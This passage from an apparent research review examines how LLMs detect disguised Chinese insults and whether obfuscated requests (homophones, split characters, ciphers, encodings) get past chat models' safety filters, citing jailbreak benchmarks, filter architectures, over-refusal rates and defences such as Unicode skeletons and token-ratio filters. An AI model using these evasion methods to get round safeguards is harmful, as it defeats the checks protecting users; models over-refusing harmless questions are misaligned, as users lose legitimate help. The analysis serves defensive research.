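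The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are probably too low for current models. The paper also gives an F1 score for each model, but these can't be ordinary F1 scores. GPT-4o-mini caught 85.5% of the plain toxic sentences and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the harmless ones, which would give an F1 of about 0.91, but the paper reports 0.60.

### The wording of the prompt

With an English translation of the same prompt, the models caught fewer toxic sentences, especially disguised ones. The average detection rate fell from 86.2% to 80.8% on plain sentences and from 70.8% to 58.3% on disguised ones. GPT-4o was affected most. Its average on disguised sentences fell from 72.6% to 44.3%, although its rate on plain ones fell only four points, to 77.3%. GLM-4-Air, a Chinese model, scored about the same in both languages. The researchers conclude that models do better when the prompt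 and the text are in the same language, which fits the averages but doesn't explain why the effect was so uneven.

Smaller changes in wording mattered just as much. The researchers tested three of the models with a shorter and a longer version of the prompt. The shorter one asked whether a sentence was toxic without defining the term. With it, Qwen-turbo, previously the best of the nine models, caught an average of 45% of the altered sentences, down from 86%, while the small model Qwen2.5-7B stayed at about 70%. The longer version added examples of toxic and harmless sentences in plain spelling, and GPT-4o-mini's average fell from 67% to 40%.

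A ranking of models from a single prompt is therefore not very reliable. The finding that homophones were the hardest disguise is much more reliable, because it held for all three models with every shorter and longer prompt, in both languages.

The researchers take the higher detection rates as support for their main prompt, but they don't report how many harmless sentences the other prompts flagged. A prompt that makes a model flag fewer toxic sentences may also make it flag fewer harmless ones.

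### Why did traditional characters raise detection?

GPT-4o flagged 81.3% of the toxic sentences in plain form but 93.7% when the toxic words were in traditional characters. Six other models also flagged more, two of them by less than one percentage point. DeepSeek-V3 flagged slightly fewer, and Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 90.9% to 84.7%.

The paper suggests that traditional characters make models more sensitive to harmful content. The results with the English prompt are evidence that this isn't because models understand the insults better in that form. With that prompt, the average was 80.8% for both plain sentences and traditional characters, and GPT-4o's rate fell from 77.3% to 74.5%. Better understanding should have helped with both prompts.

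GPT-4o also flagged more sentences in full pinyin (88.6%) than in plain characters, again only with the Chinese prompt. Pinyin without tones carries less information than the characters it replaces, so GPT-4o probably didn't understand these sentences better. It seems more likely that the unusual spelling itself led it to flag more of them. Traditional characters also stand out, because mainland writers rarely mix them into simplified text, and in CNTP the altered words are always the toxic ones.

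CNTP includes 2,696 harmless sentences but leaves them in their original form, so it can't distinguish a model that recognises more insults from one that has become more likely to flag odd spelling. Telling the two apart would require harmless sentences with a few words in traditional characters or pinyin.

Other tests give mixed results on whether models generally understand traditional characters better. *Measuring Hong Kong Massive Multi-Task Language Understanding* (2025) found that most models scored higher on a Hong Kong knowledge test in traditional characters than on a simplified version, but an earlier Taiwanese benchmark suggested the opposite for models not built for traditional Chinese.

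### What models learn from ten examples

The researchers also tried to improve detection of three disguises. They added ten examples of a disguise to the prompt, each with a label and a short explanation. Separately, they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini (trained it further) on 10, 20 or 40 examples. They also wrote a three-step prompt that told the model to look for signs of a toxic message, restore any disguised words and then decide. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, in percent.

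| Method | Split characters caught | Pinyin initials caught | Emojis caught | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 59.0 | 50.5 | 73.5 | 2.7 |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 87.1 | 92.5 | 88.4 | 4.0 |
| Three-step prompt | 97.3 | 93.6 | 93.9 | 3.2 |
| Fine-tuned on 10 examples | 98.1 | 98.6 | 95.1 | 30.6 |
| Fine-tuned on 40 examples | 99.4 | 99.2 | 96.7 | 31.3 |

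After fine-tuning on ten examples, GPT-4o-mini caught nearly all the disguised sentences, but it also wrongly flagged about 825 of the 2,696 harmless sentences, up from 73 before fine-tuning. One of the wrongly flagged sentences praised somebody for running five kilometres a day and joked that the writer's own legs would break, and the model labelled the mention of broken legs offensive.

The model clearly overcorrected, and after very little training. The researchers trained it on up to 16 examples at a time and made three passes through the data, so with ten examples they could have adjusted the model only about three times. Using 20 or 40 examples instead of ten didn't reduce the false positives. The researchers don't report how many of the examples were harmless. If few or none were, the easiest thing for the model to learn was to answer "toxic" more often.

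Putting the ten examples in the prompt worked much better. GPT-4o-mini kept most of the improvement in detection, and its false positives rose by only 1.3 points. DeepSeek-V3's detection of split characters rose from 56.0% to 81.8% and its detection of pinyin initials from 41.7% to 86.4%, while its false positives rose only from 2.2% to 2.5%. According to the abstract, both prompt examples and fine-tuning can cause overcorrection, but the paper's false-positive figures support this only for fine-tuning.

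However, they don't rule it out for the prompt examples, because the harmless sentences were not disguised. A model that learned from the examples that split characters are a sign of abuse would flag nearly every toxic sentence with split characters and still pass ordinary harmless ones, which is about what happened. Its mistakes would appear only when somebody split the characters of a harmless word.

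### Right verdict, wrong reading

Native speakers checked a sample of the models' explanations to see whether the models understood what they flagged. With ten examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini misread 73% of the sampled sentences with split characters, 60% of those with pinyin initials and 30% of those with emojis. DeepSeek-V3 did about as badly on split characters and initials and worse on emojis, misreading 47%. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini misread 74% of the sentences with split characters, 63% of those with initials and 43% of those with emojis.

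One sentence said that somebody looked like a 犭侯, which is 猴 ("monkey") split in two. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini restored this as 狗 ("dog"), which has the same left side. It also misread the split word for "discriminated against" as a sexual insult. The model still got credit for catching the sentence, which was toxic, even though the sentence did not contain the insults it described.

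The paper doesn't give the sample sizes, but nearly all the percentages fit samples of 23 to 31 explanations. With samples that small, the difference between 60% and 73% may be due to chance. The researchers report no misreading rate for the standard prompt, so it is unclear whether the examples and the fine-tuning made the models misread more often. Xiao and colleagues had already noticed the problem in 2024, when GPT-4o correctly flagged a sentence with homophones and named the offensive string but couldn't explain what was offensive about it.

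With the three-step prompt, the misreading rates fell to 48% for split characters, 39% for initials and 13% for emojis. One possible reason is the order of the answer. The standard prompt asked for the verdict before the toxic words, so the model had already given a verdict when it had to name them. The three-step prompt required it to restore the message first. Guo and colleagues had found that step-by-step reasoning made models miss more sound-alikes, but their prompt asked for a general analysis, while the three-step prompt listed common disguises and included worked examples of undoing them.

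### Training on harmless disguises too

*Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) suggests that the choice of training examples matters more than the fine-tuning itself. Lee, Kim and colleagues paired toxic sentences with similar neutral ones and disguised both in the same way, so a model could not use odd spelling to tell them apart.

They fine-tuned three classifiers on 5,505 such pairs. One of them, a multilingual model called XLM-R, had an F1 score of 95 out of 100 on plain text but 54 on disguised text when trained only on plain sentences. Training it on disguised pairs raised those scores to 96 and 90. The other two classifiers also improved on disguised text without getting worse on plain text.

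This shows that training on disguised text doesn't have to make a model worse on ordinary text. It doesn't directly test why GPT-4o-mini overcorrected, because the language, type of model and amount of data were different.

A model can score high on classification without being able to read the sentences. Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to restore disguised neutral sentences. It scored 36 out of 100 on how closely its letters matched the original, while three native speakers averaged 82 on a sample of 500.

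### A test with jokes as well as insults

Lin and colleagues' benchmark of Chouxiang language, Mouse, has 1,099 items collected from platforms such as Tieba, Bilibili and Weibo, with some added by people who use the style. Unlike CNTP, Mouse includes disguised jokes, complaints and everyday remarks, so it can test whether models wrongly flag them. Three annotators labelled each item, and the majority label was used.

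Fourteen models attempted six tasks. In four, they translated each item into standard Chinese, judged whether it was toxic, chose the writer's intention from eight options, and identified whether it used disguises based on sound, appearance or meaning. In the other two, which used 100 items each, they chose the correct meaning from three options and picked the phrase that best completed a conversation.

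The translation score gives full credit for a correct translation, half credit for a partly correct one and none for the rest:

score = share fully correct + ½ × share partly correct

DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best score, 0.494. It translated 44.9% of the items correctly, so another 9% must have been partly correct, and it failed on the remaining 46%.

Models did much better when given the possible answers. Doubao-Seed-1.8, from the Chinese company ByteDance, chose the right meaning 94% of the time but translated only 41% of the items correctly. The two tasks used different selections of items, but a likely reason for the gap is that recognising a meaning is easier than producing it. A model that can't interpret an emoji may still identify which of three options fits. Moderation is closer to the translation task because nobody supplies a list of possible meanings.

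Models did little better than chance at identifying the type of disguise. Lin and colleagues measured this with balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success on items that contain a type of disguise and items that don't, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 0.562. The low scores may be partly due to overlapping categories, since one emoji can work through both its appearance and the sound of its name. The researchers don't report how well people do on this task. A model also doesn't need to identify the type of disguise to understand the text.

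The best accuracy for toxicity was 0.751, from Doubao-Seed-1.8. This figure combines missed insults with false alarms, but one can separate them using the other scores in the paper. F1 can also be written as

F1 = 2 × correct flags ÷ (2 × correct flags + all errors)

Out of every 100 items, GPT-5.2 missed an estimated 10 toxic ones and wrongly flagged about 20 of the 54 harmless ones. These estimates come from the paper's reported scores. GPT-5.2's accuracy of 0.694 means it made 30.6 errors per 100 items, and its F1 of 0.698 then implies about 35.4 toxic items correctly flagged. The paper's reported correlations between each model's verdicts and the labels fit only if about 46 of every 100 items were toxic. The last two columns of the table give the same estimates for all four leading models.

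| Model | Translation score | Correct meaning chosen (%) | Toxicity accuracy (%) | Toxic items caught (%, estimated) | Harmless items flagged (%, estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.494 | 75 | 73.1 | 79 | 32 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 0.448 | 94 | 75.1 | 60 | 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.441 | 82 | 69.4 | 78 | 37 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.404 | 83 | 65.5 | 82 | 48 |

Three of these four models flagged about a third to a half of the harmless items. By contrast, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 flagged under 3% of CNTP's harmless sentences, which were spelled normally. The smaller Qwen3-4B apparently labeled about 98% of all items in Mouse toxic.

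The disguises are probably not the only reason. Chouxiang humour is often crude, and *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) found that every model it tested was more likely to flag harmless comments if they contained an offensive term. Some of the toxicity labels are also doubtful, since reviewers approved only 94% of them. The researchers didn't test the same jokes in plain spelling, so their results don't isolate the effect of the disguises.

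### Which disguises were hardest to decode?

Lin and colleagues found disguises based on appearance the hardest to decode, whereas in CNTP homophones were the hardest to detect. These results don't necessarily conflict. A program generated the homophones in CNTP, such as 外挂列早 for 歪瓜裂枣 ("crooked melons and cracked dates", meaning ugly or inferior people). Mouse comes mainly from real posts and its expressions tend to be common, so models may have memorised more of its homophones. The visual category in Mouse is also broader, with inverted pinyin and emojis that stand for something they resemble, such as a skull for "bone", as well as split characters.

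Many items in Mouse mix several types of disguise, so their effects are hard to separate, but one difference was clear. Models translated homophones better when they had correctly recognised that an item contained them, whereas recognising a visual disguise didn't improve translation, perhaps because knowing that an emoji stands for something it resembles doesn't reveal what that thing is.

All the models translated toxic items less well than harmless ones. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because people disguise toxic messages more heavily to get them past moderation. Models trained to avoid abusive language may also soften the insults when they translate them, so a lower score may not always mean that the model failed to understand.

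Larger models generally translated better, but Qwen3-14B scored slightly higher than Qwen3-32B, which the researchers attribute to "overthinking" by the larger model. In one item, a viewer tells a streamer to hurry up and start, with an emoji replacing the first syllable of "streamer". The 14B model read the emoji as "pig" (*zhū*, close to the correct *zhǔ*) and left the second syllable disguised, but kept the request to hurry up. The 32B model answered with a well-known tongue twister about soldiers running up a hill. But both models translated 16.8% of the items correctly, and the larger one did better on three of the other five tasks, so there is little evidence of a general problem.

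The paper reports human scores only for completing conversations. Three people who knew Chouxiang culture averaged 95%, and two who didn't averaged 64%. Doubao-Seed-1.8 scored 78%, Qwen3-Max 67% and GPT-5.2 56%. Five people are too few for a precise comparison, but the gap between the two groups is large. Many of these messages are readable to a particular community rather than to Chinese speakers in general, so a human moderator from outside that community might do no better than a model.

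### A judge that also competed

DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best translation score, but it also graded all the translations, including its own. Language models often favour their own answers when they act as judges. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found this bias even when a program could check whether an answer met the criteria. Some judges were over 50% more likely to pass an answer that failed the criteria if it was their own.

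In Mouse, the judge could compare each translation with a human one. This should reduce favouritism but may not eliminate it, since *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that models that process images favoured their own answers even when they had a reference answer.

Researchers disagree about the size of this bias. A model may choose its own wrong answer because the question is hard and it is guessing. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated the experiments of four well-known papers and attributed 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, on average, to this uncertainty. According to *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), stronger models often prefer their own answers because those answers are better, but harmful bias remains where the judge is bad at the task itself. That is a concern here because DeepSeek-V3.2 failed to translate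 nearly half the items.

Lin and colleagues compared the judge with human experts on 150 items and found strong agreement, typically between 0.8 and 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the scores are roughly right, but it doesn't show whether the remaining errors favoured one model. DeepSeek-V3.2 led Doubao-Seed-1.8 by only 0.046, so about 50 undeserved full marks among 1,099 items would account for its lead. The scores are therefore reliable enough to show that the best models fail on about half the items, but not that DeepSeek-V3.2 is the best translator. Grading some translations with a different model would have helped settle this. Doubao-Seed-1.8 came first in four of the other five tasks, which had fixed answers and needed no judge.

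### What does a correct flag prove?

DeepSeek-V3.2 evidently flagged many toxic items that it couldn't fully translate. It flagged about 79% of the toxic items, but its translation score on them was below its overall 0.494, so it translated fewer than half of them correctly. This means that for at least 29 of every 100 toxic items, or over a third of those it flagged, it gave the right verdict but a wrong or incomplete translation.

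Some of those flags may still have had a good basis. CNTP's disguised version of the insult about melons and dates begins "They're all a bunch of", which people often follow with something unkind. A model could reasonably suspect an insult without decoding the rest. But it couldn't tell how severe the insult was or always know whom the writer was attacking, and it might also flag an affectionate joke with the same wording.

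A correct flag in CNTP is even weaker evidence that a model understood the text, because the researchers disguised only the toxic sentences and a model could score well just by flagging odd spelling. Wang and colleagues warn against treating unusual writing itself as a sign of harm.

Asking a model for its reasons helps show whether it understood the text, but the answer isn't conclusive. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, a GPT model told to explain why harmless comments were toxic gave vague, all-purpose reasons, such as that "Can you read?" was probably meant to belittle someone. A model's explanation also may not reflect how it reached its verdict, so a bad explanation doesn't prove that it misread the text. A correctly restored message is stronger evidence of understanding, especially if the model writes it out before giving its verdict.

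## Does obfuscation also get past the safety filters of chat models?

A disguised request, unlike a disguised post, works only if the chat model can interpret it. For example, if a service blocked every question containing 压力 ("pressure"), a user could write 鸭梨 ("pear") instead, but a model that took the word literally would answer a question about pears.

A disguised request therefore gets a harmful answer only if the filter passes it, the chat model understands it and the model then answers instead of refusing:

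P(harmful answer) = P(passes the filter) × P(understood, if passed) × P(answered, if understood)

A more capable model can be either more or less safe, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 80% of disguised requests pass the filter, the model understands 30% of those, and it answers 10% of the ones it understands. It then gives harmful answers to 2.4% of all disguised requests. A more capable model that understood 90% but was no better at refusing would give harmful answers to 7.2%. If it also recognised what the requests were asking for, and answered only 1% of those it understood, the rate would fall to 0.7%.

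Many services check the model's answer as well as the request. The answer is often in ordinary spelling even when the request is obfuscated, so this second check may not have to decode anything.

### Filters that read less than the model

Most commercial systems run safety checks with separate guard models, according to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026). Running a second model adds cost, which gives operators a reason to keep it small. But a small guard model may be unable to decode obfuscated text that the chat model reads easily. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued in *Jailbroken* that safety mechanisms therefore need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect.

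The gap is widest when the filter only matches keywords, and some large services seem to have used such filters recently. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) studied Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen in March 2025. The researchers sent each service 80 politically sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and repeated every question five times. They also decrypted the traffic between their browser and the service, which showed at what stage each block happened.

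All five services blocked some questions on arrival and some answers during or after generation. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi also blocked some exchanges around the web search that can precede an answer. Doubao and Qwen mostly blocked questions on arrival (89% and 74% of their blocks), while Baidu-Chat and DeepSeek mostly blocked answers (79% and 62%). On DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, users sometimes saw part of an answer before an error message replaced it.

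Every question blocked on arrival contained a keyword or combination of keywords that triggered the filter on its own. Four of the services blocked the same questions on arrival all five times. A keyword list would behave this way, though a single word could also trigger a trained classifier. Blocking of answers was much less consistent, presumably because the model wrote a different answer each time. These filters enforce Chinese censorship rules, so the study doesn't show how the services screen requests for help with other things, such as fraud.

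### Safety training that covers less than general training

Chat models also learn to refuse harmful requests, but this safety training uses far fewer examples than their general training, which covers an enormous variety of writing, including slang, codes and odd spellings. Most of the safety examples are probably in ordinary writing. A model may therefore learn to follow instructions in forms where it never learned to refuse harmful ones. Wei and colleagues named this mismatched generalisation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still gives much the same explanation, adding that safety training tends to fit the particular patterns in its examples too closely.

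Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests and put them into a standard computer encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear answers to 29 of them, mostly because it couldn't read the text. The more capable GPT-4 gave no unclear answers. It refused 21 of the requests and answered 11, though it had refused nearly all of them in plain English, so its greater ability had created a weakness that GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't have.

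They expected this to continue as models learned to read more codes. For example, GPT-4 couldn't reliably read text with every letter shifted 13 places along the alphabet, and they suggested that GPT-5 might. By 2026, Sweigart had found models that could read such text, but Claude Opus 4.6's safety filters also reacted to the disguise.

Giving a model more time to reason doesn't necessarily make its safety filters harder to get past. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that longer reasoning made models better at ignoring instructions hidden in data, but barely changed how they handled harmful requests. The prompts had told the models to ignore hidden instructions, so extra reasoning could help them follow that rule. Whether a request is harmful is often ambiguous, and more reasoning may not settle it.

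### Refusing, complying and failing to understand

A test that counts only harmful answers can't distinguish a model that fails to understand an obfuscated request from one that understands it and refuses. Maddula separated these cases by sorting responses into four categories: harmful compliance (the model understands the request and gives usable help), safe response (it understands but gives no such help), comprehension failure, and indeterminate (the output is empty or garbled). He gave 300 harmful English requests, each in plain form and six altered forms, to five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the results in percent, leaving out the few indeterminate answers.

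| Form of the request | Harmful compliance | Safe response | Comprehension failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 22.9 | 76.9 | 0.3 |
| Emojis added | 20.3 | 79.6 | 0.1 |
| Invisible characters added | 17.2 | 82.1 | 0.7 |
| Look-alike letters | 16.9 | 76.3 | 6.3 |
| Numbers for letters | 2.4 | 60.4 | 36.5 |
| Several methods combined | 2.4 | 62.4 | 34.5 |
| Encoded | 0.1 | 32.9 | 65.6 |

Models appear almost ten times safer when numbers replace letters in a request, mostly because they fail to read it. The models complied with plain requests 343 times. When numbers replaced letters in those same requests, the models misunderstood 242, handled 67 safely and still complied with 26. With encoded text, models often said they had decoded a request and then answered a different one; Mistral 7B responded to one harmful request with a recipe for tomato sauce.

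The averages mostly reflect Mistral 7B, which produced 85% of all the harmful answers and complied with 91% of the plain requests. With emojis added, its compliance rose to 99% but Gemma 2 9B's fell from 12% to 0.3%, although both models understood all of these requests. The emoji version also changed the wording around the request, so the emojis may not have caused these changes.

Mistral 7B complied less often with the disguised requests it understood than with plain ones, the opposite of what we would expect if mismatched generalisation were a large problem for these models. When numbers replaced letters, it misunderstood 84% of the requests and complied with 8%. After allowing for indeterminate answers, it complied with between 53% and 69% of those it understood, compared with 91% of the plain ones. The true share could be higher, because Maddula counted every short refusal as a safe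 response, even though a model can refuse a text that looks suspicious without understanding it. The study also had no harmless disguised requests, which would have shown how often the models refused merely because of the odd spelling.

The labels for the hardest disguises are also uncertain. A large language model assigned most of them, and a person checked 29 of its "comprehension failure" labels for number spellings, encodings and combined methods. The person agreed with 19 but thought two of the answers were harmful. If the same share of all 2,048 such labels were wrong in this way, the models would have given about 140 harmful answers beyond the 74 recorded. Even then, they would have complied with only about 5% of these requests, compared with 23% of plain ones, though two answers are too few for a reliable estimate.

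Maddula also tested a larger model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, but reported it separately because part of its run used different settings. It misunderstood only 4% of the requests that had numbers in place of letters and handled 94% safely. It complied with five of these 300 requests, compared with three when they were written plainly. Ideally, a more capable model would read more disguised requests and still refuse them, as this one usually did.

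### Why two similar tests disagree

A month later, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) reported a far higher figure in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*. They gave 50 disguised requests to each of seven small open models, including four that Maddula had tested, and counted 62% of the answers as harmful. That figure includes answers rated "partial", which contained some harmful content with heavy caveats or missing details. Only 7% were fully harmful.

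Niloy and Rahaman counted 30 of Llama 3.1 8B's 50 answers to disguised requests as harmful, but only one of its 250 answers to all kinds of request was fully harmful, so at least 29 of the 30 were only partly harmful. Phi-4, which rated the answers, was also one of the seven models tested, and a preliminary human check found much lower rates of harm. The 62% is therefore weak evidence that disguising requests gets usable harmful help from these models. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) describes a classroom exercise with an Italian 7-billion-parameter model in which obfuscation was the least successful of seven families of techniques, with a 9% success rate.

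Niloy and Rahaman also tried scoring answers with a program that searched for refusal phrases such as "I can't". The program matched only straight apostrophes, so it counted at least 80 refusals with curly apostrophes as successful attacks. This error made Llama 3.1 8B appear more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3 8B. With Phi-4 as the judge, the two models were almost equally vulnerable.

### Disguised requests in Chinese

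In *CSSBench*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested ten Chinese models with at most 8 billion parameters, the kind that might run on a phone or a cheap server. The test has about 900 harmful requests in six subject areas, written as open, multiple-choice or true-false questions. The researchers disguised the sensitive words in four ways: with pinyin, with substitute characters (homophones, traditional forms and Martian script), by mixing in emojis, Latin letters, digits or symbols, and with invisible characters. Split characters and inverted text don't have categories of their own.

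Another model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, judged the answers. The table shows the percentage of requests that got an unsafe answer in each subject area. The researchers report only the relative change from plain to disguised requests, so the Qwen3-8B figures for plain requests are estimates based on that change.

| Subject | Ten models, disguised | Qwen3-8B, plain (estimated) | Qwen3-8B, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
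| Adult content | 53–77 | 38 | 76 |
| Fraud and hate | 34–54 | 29 | 45 |
| Illegal activities | 27–44 | 25 | 36 |
| Public and political safety | 32–43 | 29 | 32 |
| Health misinformation | 11–27 | 9 | 14 |
| Privacy leaks | 5–14 | 5 | 5 |

Every model gave unsafe answers to more than half of the disguised requests for adult content, but to no more than 14% of those involving private data. Open questions, the format closest to how people normally use a chat model, got unsafe answers about 45% to 65% of the time, compared with about 30% for multiple-choice questions.

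These rates are probably higher than they would be under a stricter definition of "unsafe", because the researchers counted answers that Qwen3Guard labelled "controversial" as unsafe. They also had no category for failing to understand, so a harmless answer from a model that misread the request counted as safe.

To test for excessive refusals, the researchers added 250 harmless questions on sensitive subjects. One asks how the sexual descriptions in the classic novel *Jin Ping Mei* differ in literary value from those in cheap pornography. They then combined both kinds of error into one score:

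composite error = (unsafe answers + refused harmless questions) ÷ all questions

The paper repeats this score in a column labelled as the overall rate of unsafe answers, which makes some models look more dangerous than they were. But the results by subject show how many answers were unsafe, and the remaining errors are refusals of harmless questions. Qwen3-8B, for example, made about 350 errors on 1,145 questions. About 311 were unsafe answers, which leaves 39 refusals, or 16% of the harmless questions. The next table gives the same estimates for all ten models, in percent.

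| Model | Unsafe answers, plain | Unsafe answers, disguised | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22 | 35 | 16 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29 | 39 | 49 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 31 | 36 | 79 |
| Pangu-7B | 31 | 38 | 23 |
| Pangu-1B | 28 | 36 | 36 |
| MiniCPM4-8B | 37 | 39 | 42 |
| MiniCPM4-0.5B | 38 | 39 | 77 |
| Hunyuan-7B | 39 | 36 | 76 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 34 | 31 | 77 |
| Hunyuan-0.5B | 34 | 32 | 87 |

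Qwen3-8B was clearly the safest model on plain requests, but disguising the requests removed most of its advantage. Zhou and colleagues conclude that disguises are mainly a risk for the safer models, since the others already gave many unsafe answers to plain requests. That can't be the whole explanation, because even the worst model gave unsafe answers to only 39% of the plain requests, so its rate could still have risen a lot. The Hunyuan models may also have understood fewer of the disguises, but the test didn't measure that.

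The Qwen3 models fit the idea that greater ability can make disguises more dangerous. Disguises raised the rate of unsafe answers by about 5 points for the smallest model, 10 for the middle one and 13 for the largest. But in each of the other three families, the disguises had about the same effect on the largest model as on the smallest.

The refusal figures are less reliable. The paper defines over-refusal as the share of harmless questions that a model refuses, but it describes the judge as labelling whether each answer was safe, not whether the model refused. It is also odd that Hunyuan-0.5B would refuse 87% of harmless questions and still give unsafe answers to a third of the harmful ones. If the figures are roughly right, the smallest models refused often without being much safer. The harmless questions were in ordinary spelling, so the figures don't show how often a model would refuse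 a harmless request because it was obfuscated.

### Larger and newer models

The best models of 2026 seem to resist standard disguises far better. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) altered 7,826 harmful requests in six fixed ways and gave all 46,956 versions to each of two Anthropic models. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed. Claude Opus 4.8 gave 80 harmful answers (0.17%) and Claude Fable 5 gave 17 (0.04%).

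These rates are minimums, because the judges saw only answers that an automatic scorer had already flagged, but even a large undercount wouldn't bring them close to the one in three for the small Chinese models. The six methods also included role-play and a request to write an encyclopedia-style article, which don't disguise any words. Failure to understand is unlikely to be the main reason for the low rates, since even Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, could read a simple cipher. Franco's results are good evidence that a model can read a disguise and still refuse, at least with well-known encodings and ciphers. They don't show whether the same models would do as well with Chinese homophones or split characters, which were not among the six methods.

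## What makes moderation more robust?

A platform can standardise the characters in a post, check whether the text looks unusual, try to restore the original words, and train its moderation model on disguised examples. These steps handle different disguises. For instance, standardising characters can reverse look-alike letter swaps but not homophone swaps.

### Standardising the characters

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) describes the standard way to detect look-alikes. It was written for identifiers such as domain names, where somebody might type "scope" in Cyrillic letters to imitate the Latin word. A program converts each string into a "skeleton" in four steps:

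1. Separate accented letters into a letter and an accent.
2. Delete invisible characters.
3. Replace each remaining character with its representative from a table. Cyrillic с becomes Latin c, for example, and œ becomes o followed by e.
4. Repeat the first step, in case the replacements introduced new accented letters.

Two strings count as look-alikes if their skeletons are identical, so a moderation system could compare the skeletons of posts with those of banned words. For text that mixes writing directions, the program first puts the characters in the order they appear on screen, which should also undo the effects of some of the hidden control characters in Tran's catalogue.

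The blogger paultendo, in *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, counts about 6,565 characters in the table and considers its coverage the weak point. The table also pairs characters that look alike when upright, so it can't be expected to connect ǝ with e. Undoing "ollǝɥ" requires a separate table of inverted letters.

Skeletons can cause filters to flag harmless text. The Russian word сор ("litter") has the same skeleton as the English word "cop", so a ban on one would also block the other. The digit 1 becomes the letter l, which makes "A1" identical to the name "Al". The Unicode Consortium therefore warns against using skeletons as a cleaned-up version of the text. Even deleting invisible characters can change the meaning. One Persian word in the standard means "a letter" with an invisible character in the middle and "names" without it. The standard doesn't include error rates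 for moderation.

Split characters need a different table, because two characters have to be combined into one. Wang and colleagues point to chaizi, a public list of character components. A program could use such a list in reverse to turn 彳亍 into 行 and 口巴 into 吧. If the components have been replaced with look-alikes, the program would first have to convert them, for example from カロ to 力口, and then combine them into 加.

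But a program that rejoins split characters could also combine many neighbouring characters by mistake. It could turn the ordinary word 女子 ("woman") into 好 ("good"), because 好 consists of 女 and 子. The program therefore has to check whether the combined character makes more sense in the sentence. It could also search both the original and the combined text for banned words, so that a wrong combination doesn't hide one.

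Neither table helps with homophones such as 形吧.

### Measuring characters per token

A system can also look for signs of disguise without trying to read the message. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, use the fact that tokenizers have single tokens for common words but must build unusual strings from short pieces. Their filter calculates

characters per token = number of characters ÷ number of tokens

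and flags a text if the result is below a threshold. In their example, an English passage of 613 characters takes 128 tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer, or 4.8 characters per token. When every letter is shifted three places along the alphabet, the passage still has 613 characters but takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92, so the filter passes the first version and flags the second. This costs almost nothing, since the chat model has to tokenize the text anyway.

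Zychlinski and Kainan tested the filter on about 20,000 English prompts and five altered versions of each: shifted letters, reversed text, numbers for letters, and two computer encodings. Overall accuracy was between 99.7% and 99.9%. They don't report false positives separately, but the accuracy figures allow an estimate. Accuracy was the same for every alteration except reversed text, which was slightly harder to detect. This suggests that nearly all the errors were the same unaltered prompts, wrongly flagged and counted again in each comparison.

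| Tokenizer | Threshold | Ordinary prompts flagged (%, estimated) | Reversed prompts missed (%, estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

These error rates may be slightly too low, because the researchers seem to have chosen each threshold on the same prompts they used to test it. The filter needs no information about how a text was altered, so it may also work on other encodings and on upside-down text. But the researchers tested only the five alterations they had used to set the thresholds.

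The average number of characters per token is much less useful when only a few words are disguised. Suppose an ordinary message has 600 characters and 125 tokens. If one five-letter word then takes five tokens instead of one, the average falls only from 4.8 to 4.7. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest checking short stretches of the text instead, and show an example with five tokens at a time. They don't give error rates for this version. A message of 100 tokens contains 96 such stretches, and any of them could cause a false alarm, for instance if it contains an unusual name.

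Chinese is a bigger problem. At the 1.2 characters per token that Edman and colleagues measured, practically all of it would fall below the threshold. Zychlinski and Kainan's solution is to recognise such text with a second tokenizer, from the old model GPT-2, which breaks most Chinese characters into several fragments. It uses six tokens for the three characters of 你好吗 ("how are you?"). When each token is turned back into text separately, the fragments add up to more characters than the original had:

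total length of the separately decoded tokens ÷ length of the text > 1

For ordinary English, the ratio is exactly 1. This lets the system exempt Chinese from the main filter, but the researchers do not address disguised Chinese. Characters per token would probably not help much in detecting it, because if every character takes one token, 行吧, 形吧 and 彳亍口巴 all score exactly 1.

### Restoring the words before judging them

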